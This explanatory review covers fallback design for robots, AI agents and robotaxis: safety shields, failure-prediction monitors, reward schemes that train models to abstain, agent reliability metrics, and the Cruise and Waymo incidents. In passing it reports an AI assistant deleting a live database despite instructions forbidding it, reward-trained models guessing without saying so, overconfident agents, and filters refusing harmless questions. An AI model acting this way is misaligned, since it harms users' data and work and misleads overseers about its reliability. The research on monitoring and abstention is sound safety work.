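1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Retrace its recent path to the last position where the shield allowed some action.
3. Replan, with more candidate sequences over a shorter period.
4. Ask a person to take over remotely, and save the recording for later analysis.

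The stopping-distance rule keeps the first response available because the robot never enters a state from which it calculates that it couldn't brake. The later responses are ways to resume the task. The shield takes 14 milliseconds, while a full decision on the robot's own computer typically takes 590, so the design runs the shield in the fast control loop and uses the learned ranking whenever it becomes available.

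Zhong and colleagues ran each configuration through 600 simulated episodes of household-style tasks.

| Configuration | Task finished | Collision | Stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Policy and shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Learned ranking, no shield | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Learned ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Random choice and shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

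The last row shows why designers should report how often a system uses its fallback as well as how often it collides. A robot that picks its actions at random behind a shield has a lower collision rate than the unshielded policy, and even than the learned ranking without a shield, but it finishes fewer than a third of its tasks and gets stuck in more than a fifth. Each use of the fallback also causes some disruption, such as a blocked aisle or a call to a remote operator, which a collision rate does not include.

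The shield accounts for most of the drop in collisions. Adding the ranking to the shield raised task success by 7 percentage points, which chance would not easily explain, but the full system's 3-point lead over ranking alone could well be due to chance. The shield did not eliminate collisions, and its guarantee covers only hazards that appear in the robot's model of itself and its surroundings. Zhong and colleagues list some hazards the model omits, including a transparent obstacle, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, and a person who steps into the robot's path after the check.

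### Predicting that a policy is about to fail

A robot can fail at a task without breaking any safety rule, for instance by closing its gripper beside a cup and carrying on as if it held one. To catch this, a monitor has to check the policy as well as the surroundings. Designers seldom have recordings of every way a policy can fail, and producing them could damage the robot. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that avoids this problem by learning only from successful runs and that uses two signals.

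The first signal measures how unfamiliar the scene is. Two small neural networks receive the policy's internal summary of what the robot observes. One has fixed random weights, and the team trains the other to reproduce its output on scenes from successful runs. The signal is the gap between the two outputs, which is small on familiar scenes and larger on new ones.

The second signal measures how uncertain the policy's actions are. The policies in the study generate actions partly at random, so the monitor can draw many short action sequences for the same scene and estimate their *entropy*, which is low when the samples cluster tightly around a few options and high when they scatter. The monitor uses entropy rather than overall spread because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side will produce two very different sets of actions while working normally.

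FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals, each summed over a short time window, exceed their thresholds. It sets the thresholds from 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that finds a level that a chosen share of successful runs, say 95%, should stay below. This can limit false alarms in familiar conditions, but it gives no guarantee about missed failures because the data contains no failures.

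In the simulated tests, robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object into place. In the tests with real robots, they folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair. The team provoked failures by changing, for example, the size of the blocks or the starting position of the rope.

| Version of the monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Average time of alarm, as a share of the longest allowed run |
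|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive threshold | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal alone is enough | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The team's main result, in the first row, is a balanced accuracy of 0.78, against 0.69 for the best of four earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. It ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing the chair. In a task with a one-minute limit, the average alarm would come 18 seconds after the start. To design a fallback, an engineer needs to know how much time remains before the damage is done, which this figure does not measure.

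The conformal guarantee does not cover the sensitive threshold in the first row. Römer and colleagues also chose the threshold type and time window length by how well they worked on these same tasks, so the monitor may do less well on new tasks.

### Most alarms can be false

A monitor's usefulness depends heavily on how often the system fails. Suppose a driverless car fails on 1 trip in 10,000, and its monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of good trips. In a million trips, the car fails 100 times. The monitor catches 95 of these failures and misses 5. It also stops the car on 1% of the 999,900 good trips, which is 9,999 times. About 99% of the 10,094 stops are therefore unnecessary.

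The next table gives the share of unnecessary stops at other failure rates. The last column uses the error rates of FIPER's sensitive version.

| Failure rate | Catches 95%, flags 1% of good trips | Catches 92%, flags 35% of good trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 77% |
| 1 in 100 | 51% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 99.97% |

As a policy improves, a larger share of its monitor's alarms are false, even if the monitor doesn't change. If the policy fails on 1 trip in 10,000, the monitor can flag no more than about 1 good trip in 10,500 if half of its stops are to be justified.

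An error rate is a much stricter limit when it applies to a whole trip than when it applies to a single check. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 12,000 checks in a 20-minute drive. If the checks were independent, each could have a false-alarm rate of only about 1 in 1.2 million to keep the rate for the whole trip at 1%. Successive checks see almost the same scene, so the actual limit per check is looser, but a 1% error rate per check would still cause constant interruptions.

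A monitor may still be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. In the example, the car makes about 105 unnecessary stops for every failure it catches. If stopping always prevents the harm, the monitor is worth having when a failure is more than about 105 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. A fatal crash is easily that much worse than a brief pause in a car park, but the comparison is much less clear if the car stops on a motorway. Designers can tolerate far more false alarms if the car's first response is mild, such as slowing slightly and checking again instead of braking to a halt.

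### When a correct prediction does not help

The example assumes that the fallback works whenever the alarm is correct. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *The Intervention Paradox*, using AI agents built from language models. They trained a small model, the critic, to predict during a task whether the agent would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen failing case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to what the agent read.

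When the system undid agents' actions on questions that require facts from several documents, none of the three agents improved, and one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38%. The drop came from interruptions in the first two steps, when that agent was already on course to answer correctly. After an interruption, it often abandoned the right answer and began an unnecessary search, which led to more interruptions.

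The paper explains the results with a short calculation. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own. Let *r* be the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

Intervention helps only if the agent's failure rate *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of failures that intervention rescues and *d* is the share of successes it ruins. In a trial with simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time, and intervention rescued 12% of its failures but ruined 56% of its successes. The threshold was therefore 82%, so intervention should have helped a little. In the full test, it raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

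Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a critic with perfect predictions would have added only 4 to 8 percentage points on the document questions. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11. In one comparison, the agent succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, 51% with the critic and 49% with interruptions at random moments, so most of the harm came from the interruptions themselves. The researchers recommend a trial of 50 to 100 tasks to measure *p*, *r* and *d* before switching such a system on.

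Their fallback asked the same agent to try again, whereas *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) switches to a stronger policy, tested on a simulated robot arm. A small policy controls the arm by default, and a probe computes a risk score from that policy's internal activations. If the score crosses a threshold, a policy about nine times as large takes over for at least 30 steps. It hands back control only after the score has stayed low for a while, which prevents rapid switching. The probe was less accurate than the language-model critic, with an AUROC of 0.76 from the first 30% of a run. An early version scored no better than chance because Chen had connected it to a part of the network whose output did not change during the run.

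The small policy failed 646 of 700 runs. With the backup, the arm completed 65 of those, or 10.1%. Chen also tested two controls that used the larger policy for a similar amount of time. When the timing did not depend on the probe, the arm completed 4.6% of the failed runs, and when the handovers came at random, it completed 5.1%. The probe's timing therefore mattered, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. The simulator can give different results on different computers, and when Chen redrew the results from repeated runs, the median lead over the first control fell from 5.4 percentage points to 2.5.

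Two other remedies recovered more, though Chen estimates that both need more computation. Returning the arm to an earlier position and letting the small policy try again recovered 15.5%, and using the larger policy throughout recovered 31.9%.

The backup also spoiled 10 of the 54 runs that the small policy would have completed, so *d* is 18.5%. With *r* at 10.1%, the formula from *The Intervention Paradox* gives a threshold of about 65%, the failure rate above which the backup helps. The small policy failed 92% of the time, so the backup helped overall. At the same rates, it would hurt a policy that failed half the time. Few designers would deploy a robot that fails in two runs out of three, so this backup would probably hurt most deployed robots, though the estimate of *d* comes from just 54 runs.

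Both studies count finished tasks, which is the wrong measure for a fallback that stops the machine. Stopping doesn't finish any task, and a long enough stop makes an otherwise successful run fail. Designers accept this because a stop can prevent an injury, so they need to compare the harm it prevents with the harm and delay it causes.

### Failures too sudden to detect

Some failures leave no time for any response. If a gripper loses power, the bottle of hot water it was holding is already falling. A robot can still limit the damage by having carried the bottle where a fall would hurt nobody. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, build this into the way a robot plans its movements. The planner chooses a series of positions *x*₁ to *x*ₜ that makes the following total, added up over every step, as small as possible:

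movement cost + *w* × Σ (probability of harm × severity)

The sum covers every pairing of a possible source of harm (the robot's body, the object it carries and whatever is inside that object) with something it could harm, including people, pets and furniture. The probability is the chance of a harmful contact if a failure happens at that moment. The planner does not estimate how likely a failure is, because the method treats failures as inevitable and undetectable. The weight *w* sets how much priority the planner gives to reducing the possible harm.

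The software estimates the probability from a top-down view of the scene. It measures the area where the outline of the carried object overlaps the outline of something below it, then divides that by the smaller of the two outlines' areas. The result is 1 for a bottle held entirely over a laptop and 0 for a bottle held to one side. People set the severity values by hand.

The team also built FailBench, a simulator for studying what happens after a failure. It lists 19 types of failure, including a dead motor, a loose joint, a drifting sensor, a weak grip and a flat battery. FailBench changes the simulated physics of the affected part, so when a shoulder joint fails, the whole arm drops onto the table. The simulator records where and how hard it hits.

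The published test is much narrower than the simulator. It covers four paths for one robot arm moving an object across a table, and the only failure is dropping the object. Hitting a valuable item has a severity of 10, and hitting an ordinary one has a severity of 2. The team simulated each path 60 times with a 25% chance of a drop, so each result is based on about 15 drops.

| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total with *w* = 1 | Harm in simulation |
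|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The method correctly identified the safest path and the most harmful one. The predicted harm was close to the simulated harm for paths 3 and 4, but for paths 1 and 2 the simulated harm was roughly 10 and 13 times the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a purely geometric estimate is too simple. It leaves out how objects move after a fall, and a dropped object can bounce or roll into something that was never beneath it.

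The choice of *w* matters as much as the estimate. At *w* = 1, the value used in the test, the planner would pick path 2, which did the most harm of the four. At any weight between about 1.2 and 4.7, it would pick path 3, which required 6% more movement but did one-fourteenth of the harm.

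## Can a system learn when to give up?

A separate monitor has to infer from its measurements that a policy is about to fail. The policy may have better evidence, such as a calculation that contradicts an earlier one, so designers can try to train it to choose the fallback itself. The usual way of training AI agents makes this harder because it teaches them to guess.

### Why rewarding only success teaches guessing

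When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, they usually give a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of solving a mathematics problem. A guess earns 0.02 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so the model learns to guess however poor its chances are.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model trained this way that got stuck on a geometry problem and wrote, "Given the time constraints, I'll guess 1." Someone who sees only the final answer can't tell that it was a guess. A wrong guess does little harm in a mathematics exercise, but an agent that edits files and runs commands can corrupt a database by guessing.

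### Putting a price on giving up

Arora and colleagues add a third outcome. The model receives 1 for success, *c* for carrying out a safe fallback and 0 for an error, where *c* is between 0 and 1. Depending on the task, the fallback might be to admit not knowing, restore a database to its earlier state or hand the task to another model.

Under this reward, an attempt that succeeds with probability *p* earns 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p* on average, while the fallback earns *c* for certain. A policy that maximises its average reward therefore attempts the task only if *p* is greater than *c*. At *c* = 0, only success earns a reward, so the policy always attempts the task.

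Designers can work out *c* from the harm an error would do. For an agent that edits a customer database, a successful edit might be worth 1 unit, undoing everything and telling the user 0, and a corrupted database −*L*. An attempt is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), so *c* should equal that fraction. If a corrupted database is 9 times as bad as a successful edit is good, *c* is 0.9.

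| Edit | Chance of success | Average value of an attempt | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an empty column | 99.5% | 0.995 − 0.045 = 0.95 | Attempt |
| Rename a column that other programs use | 92% | 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20 | Attempt |
| Merge two tables of customer records | 70% | 0.70 − 2.70 = −2.00 | Fall back |

Without a backup, a corrupted database might be 99 times as bad. The threshold then rises to 0.99, so the agent should leave the renaming to a person too.

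The rule treats all errors as equally bad, although a misspelled column name does far less harm than a deleted table. It also assumes that the fallback always works and is always worth the same.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* goes further than Arora and colleagues by counting it as a success when a system notices a gap in its reasoning and abstains or asks a person. That makes sense for judging a system in use, but as a training reward it would mean setting *c* to 1, and the model would gain nothing by attempting a task.

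### Why training can collapse

Developers usually train with a *policy gradient* method, which adjusts the network in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the average reward. Early in training, a model might succeed on only a fifth of its attempts. If *c* is 0.4, falling back is then the better choice, so training makes it more common. The model then attempts fewer tasks and produces fewer of the successes it needs to learn from. It may end up always falling back, even on tasks it could have learned to do.

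The method can barely move the model out of this state. Let *p*ₛ, *p*ғ and *p*ᴇ be the probabilities of success, fallback and error. The average reward is *J* = *p*ₛ + *c* *p*ғ, where *c* is the reward for a fallback. Arora and colleagues prove that, as any one outcome approaches certainty, the gradient of *J* shrinks at least in proportion to the combined probability of the other two.

A policy with three options, one for each outcome, shows the effect. The network gives each option a score, and the gradient on the score for success is positive, with size *p*ₛ(1 − *J*). With *c* = 0.4, a 98% chance of fallback and a 1% chance of success, the gradient is 0.006. When the chance of success falls to 0.1% and the chance of fallback rises to 99.8%, the gradient is a tenth as large.

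Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) log *p*ₛ + *c* log(1 − *p*ᴇ)

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rarer, and so does the second as error approaches certainty. The gradient of log *p*ₛ is the gradient of *p*ₛ divided by *p*ₛ, which cancels the small factor that made the push fade. In the three-option example, the push towards success stays at about 0.6 in both cases, roughly 100 times as strong as before in the first and 1,000 times in the second.

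The method estimates these quantities from a batch of attempts. If the batch contains *N*ₛ successes and *N*ғ fallbacks, each success gets a weight of (1 − *c*)/*N*ₛ + *c*/(*N*ₛ + *N*ғ), each fallback gets *c*/(*N*ₛ + *N*ғ) and each error gets 0. With *c* = 0.4, one success and 20 fallbacks, the success weighs 32.5 times as much as a fallback, compared with 2.5 times under the plain reward. The model still can't learn to succeed from a batch with no successes. In one experiment with *c* = 0.8, training collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per batch but not with 64.

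The logarithms also change the rule the model learns. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the new quantity is highest when the model always attempts tasks with *p* above *c* and attempts the others with probability (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) instead of never. GracefulRL's ideal policy therefore makes errors in at most a share 1 − *c* of the runs on any task. For the table merge, with *p* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.9, the model would make the attempt in a third of runs and corrupt the database in 10%, compared with 30% if it always made the attempt. A designer who wants the agent never to attempt the merge would also have to withhold permission.

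### Mazes, mathematics and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues first trained a small network to navigate mazes. It could try to reach a goal within 50 steps or walk down a clear passage to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. With *c* = 0.4, the network collapsed within a few training steps to choosing the safe square every time under two common policy gradient methods, GRPO and RLOO.

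With RLOO, the result depended heavily on *c*. At 0.1 the network almost never fell back, at 0.2 it kept some successes but soon stopped improving, and at 0.3 or more it always fell back. GracefulRL reached more goals with fewer errors than two stronger alternatives, one of which kept adjusting the fallback reward to match the network's current success rate.

The team then trained two small language models on mathematics problems, with "I don't know" as the fallback. Each model learned five levels of caution at once. A sentence at the end of each problem specified the level, from always attempting an answer (*c* = 0) to avoiding guesses (*c* = 0.8). On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the larger model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at *c* = 0 and 8.9% at *c* = 0.8, while its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points.

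That loss is large relative to the few problems the model solved in the first place. At the boldest setting it got 79.1% wrong and so at most 20.9% right, which means that it lost about one in seven of its correct answers. If it always answered at the boldest setting, its success rate at the most cautious one was 17.8%, or two right answers for every wrong one. The threshold rule for *c* = 0.8 requires at least four. The cautious model therefore still guesses more than the rule allows, perhaps because of the logarithms or because it overestimates its chances on problems this hard.

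The model's written reasoning changed too. After failing to find a method for a hexagon problem, it wrote "I'm not confident in solving this problem at this moment" and declined to answer. Some of this caution carried over to other subjects. AbstentionBench contains answerable and unanswerable questions in fields such as history and medicine. Its score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. The model's score rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size.

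In the last experiment, a language model played Minesweeper and had to decide at every turn whether to risk another move. Each board had 36 cells and six mines. Revealing every safe cell within 12 turns counted as a success, hitting a mine or making an invalid move counted as an error, and running out of turns without an error counted as the fallback.

| Training | *c* | Success | Error | Fallback |
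|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At *c* = 0.5 the model made about a third as many errors as the success-only model and also won more games. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to stay safe led it to positions that were easier to win from. The success-only model made most of its errors late in the game, when a safe move that could no longer lead to a win brought no reward but a gamble might still win. An agent close to a deadline would have the same incentive to gamble. Errors are easy to avoid in this setting, however, because a program can solve every board without guessing, and a model can play safe by revealing the same cell again.

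Arora and colleagues lacked the computing power to test coding agents or long tasks, so nobody knows whether the method would work for the database agent. They also acknowledge that a suitable fallback can be hard to specify and differs from one field to another. A model taking a mathematics test can always answer "I don't know", but an agent halfway through a database edit has to undo its changes correctly, and someone has to define what counts as correct. Training also needs an automatic way to tell successes from errors, and a sum is much easier to check than a merged customer record.

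### How well do current agents know their limits?

An agent can apply the threshold rule only if it can estimate its own chance of success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this as part of a wider study. In one of the incidents that prompted the study, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The paper divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

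| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
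| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does | Compliance, severity of harm |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and left out 24 others that contained mistakes. Each agent did each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

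Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three succeed. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. One always completes the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, so it scores 1. The other completes every task in three runs out of five, so it scores 0.04. A designer can stop giving the first agent the four tasks it fails, but can't do the same for the second because it fails every task some of the time. Because there are only five runs per task, even an agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would score 0.2 on average.

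To measure calibration, the researchers asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100%. They grouped the answers by confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and actual success rate across the groups, weighted by group size. The score is 1 minus that average. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and completes 42 of them, or 70%. On another 40 tasks it reports 50% confidence and completes 20. The average gap is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, so the score is 0.88. At a threshold of *c* = 0.8, this agent would attempt the 60 tasks, although it should fall back because its true success rate on them is only 70%.

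An agent needs good discrimination as well as good calibration, meaning it should be more confident on tasks it completes than on tasks it fails. An agent that reports 62% confidence on all 100 tasks and completes 62 of them gets a perfect calibration score of 1, but its reports don't help anyone decide which tasks to give it. The Brier score reflects both qualities by averaging the squared difference between the agent's confidence on each task and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

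Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. Over about two years of model releases, overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. The overall score excludes safety so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare catastrophe. Newer models broke fewer rules, and when they did break one, they usually charged or refunded the wrong amount.

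Most agents coped well with tools that timed out or returned errors, but merely rewording the instructions made some do much worse. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes it harder to know what needs undoing when an agent stops halfway. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to do a task.

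Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved from a low base, but most models' confidence was still no better than chance at picking out the tasks they had completed. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. All 15 models were also overconfident on τ-bench tasks, which involve changing bookings and issuing refunds and so resemble the database example more than a mathematics test does. The agents gave their estimates after finishing, when a bad edit would already have been made, and estimates made beforehand would probably be worse.

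The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, and used a language model to judge safety violations. Its results support requiring more reliability from an agent as designers give it more autonomy. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but not as a replacement for that person.

### Right once or right every time

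Newer models are much more accurate, but they still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 such questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked each question six times and calculated the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 tries in total.

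This measure is strict. A model that gets three variants right every time and the fourth right in five of six tries scores one third for the family, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six tries leave out the wrong one. The last column below shows what each model would score if its errors occurred at random on every question, at its average rate.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 tries correct | Expected if errors were random |
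|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Every model does better than it would if its errors were random, so its errors are concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are almost entirely repeatable. It has a 97.9% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of answering it correctly all four times. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

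On this test, consistency has recently risen faster than accuracy. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the single-try score rose by 7.7 percentage points and the 16-try score by 24. This is compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' findings. When a model is already right most of the time, each mistake that developers fix can make it consistently right on a whole family of questions, so the 16-try score has more room to rise.

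Listing the repeatable errors and programming a fallback for each would not generalise well, because a model that fails one question is only slightly more likely to fail its close variants. Among the 12 best models, most families of four variants with any error had errors on just one variant. Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant while rarely failing the other three. A backup model from another company may therefore make the same mistake as the main model, just as two channels in a car may share a power supply.

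People would also find it hard to guess which questions a model will get wrong. Those who took the test did worst on categories such as logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and best on visual questions, where the models were weakest. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-try score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

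Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had failed, so the error rates are weak evidence about everyday use. The models tested also had no tools and answered in a single turn, unlike deployed agents.

The models avoided committing to a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong answers. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. Since the researchers didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, these figures don't show whether the doubt was a useful warning. Some models also stopped on questions they should have answered. Safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers, although every question was harmless. Without these refusals, its 16-try score would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

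## When does stopping make things worse?

Stopping is dangerous for machines that need power or motion to stay safe. It can also be dangerous for a driverless car to stop in a bad place or at the same time as hundreds of others. Most of the fallbacks described so far end with the machine at rest, on the assumption that a machine that isn't moving can't do much harm.

### Machines that can't simply stop

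*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, concludes that no single response is safe for every machine. Stopping immediately can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, supporting a load or touching something.

A two-legged robot stays upright because its motors constantly correct small leans. If a fallback cuts the power, the robot's legs fold, and if it locks the joints instead, the robot topples over. If the robot's weight is concentrated one metre above its feet and it is leaning by 1 degree when the joints lock, it will be leaning by 20 degrees about 1.2 seconds later. Crouching or sitting down would be safer, but that requires the motors and balance software to keep working after the fault.

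A robot arm that loses power may drop its load. Brakes that lock the joints prevent this, but if the arm has pinned someone's hand against a table, they also keep the hand pinned. The right response depends on what the arm is touching, but a plain emergency stop does the same thing every time.

An aircraft has to stay under control until it lands. A small drone can hover, which looks like stopping, but hovering drains its battery.

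A car can usually stop safely, but not on a railway crossing. Suppose a 5-metre car is travelling at 30 km/h and a sensor fails just as its front bumper reaches a crossing 10 metres wide. If the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it stops 8.7 metres further on, across the tracks. If it holds its speed, it clears the crossing in 1.8 seconds. A better safeguard is to keep the car from entering a crossing until there is room to leave it, a rule that learner drivers also have to follow.

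### A car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and fled. A driverless taxi in the next lane, owned by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, then hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned.

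| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the Cruise car's lane on a crosswalk ahead, while the car speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead; immediate braking would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The car's software commands braking and steering |
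| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to rest on top of her |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The collision triggered the pullover because the software misclassified it as a side impact and tried to move the car out of traffic to a minimal risk condition. A mapping error also contributed. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, so remote staff had no chance to intervene. When they connected, within five seconds of the impact, it was already pulling over. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them.

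A second fallback limited the harm. The trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, the software detected the slip, and the car entered a degraded mode that slowed it to a halt. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so the failure occurred with every component working as designed.

The investigators also acknowledged that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Not every human driver is that careful, and the one who first hit her drove away.

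Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and Krisher (2023) reports that the updated software makes them stay where they are in similar cases. Koopman likewise recommends a short wait for remote help after any collision, even if the car blocks a lane. Cruise had been heavily criticized for stranded robotaxis that held up traffic, and Koopman suggests that this may have encouraged a design that moved the car so soon after a collision.

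### Stalled in a power cut

Two years later, Waymo's robotaxis caused trouble in the same city by waiting for remote help. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights along major roads. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some held up traffic while they waited.

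Waymo's product director told city supervisors that the cars had performed fairly well at first and that the requests overloaded the remote staff as the evening went on, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Local News Matters puts the number of disabled cars at more than 1,500. Waymo's own account doesn't include the number that stalled, so a success rate can't be calculated from the 7,000 successful crossings.

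The consequences for emergency services are also uncertain. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". San Francisco reported three events to the same regulator that directly affected the fire department's response, but added that city records can't provide a complete account. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

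A human driver would probably have crossed the junctions where the traffic lights were out by taking turns with other drivers, without asking anyone for permission. But human drivers didn't keep the city moving either. Waymo blames most of the gridlock on how many lights were out, and police had to direct traffic.

During the power cut, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about power cuts so they would cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. According to the SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, Waymo apologised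 at a hearing in March 2026 and agreed with officials that it relied too much on first responders to move its disabled cars.

### Flat batteries and flooded streets

On the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, crowds leaving San Francisco's fireworks caused a traffic jam that trapped many Waymo cars. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026), which draws on news coverage and social media posts, reports that some apparently ran out of battery and stopped in the road. Waymo staff and the fire department took several hours to clear them. A human driver in the same jam would probably have noticed the falling charge and parked while the car could still move. The article, published three days later, mentions no change by Waymo. One remedy would be to reserve some charge that the car may use only to get off the road.

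Flooding has led autonomous cars both to stop when they should have kept going and to keep going when they should have stopped. By spring 2026, several Waymo cars had driven into flooded streets, and one passenger had to escape through a window. The company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and restricted its service in severe weather, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026).

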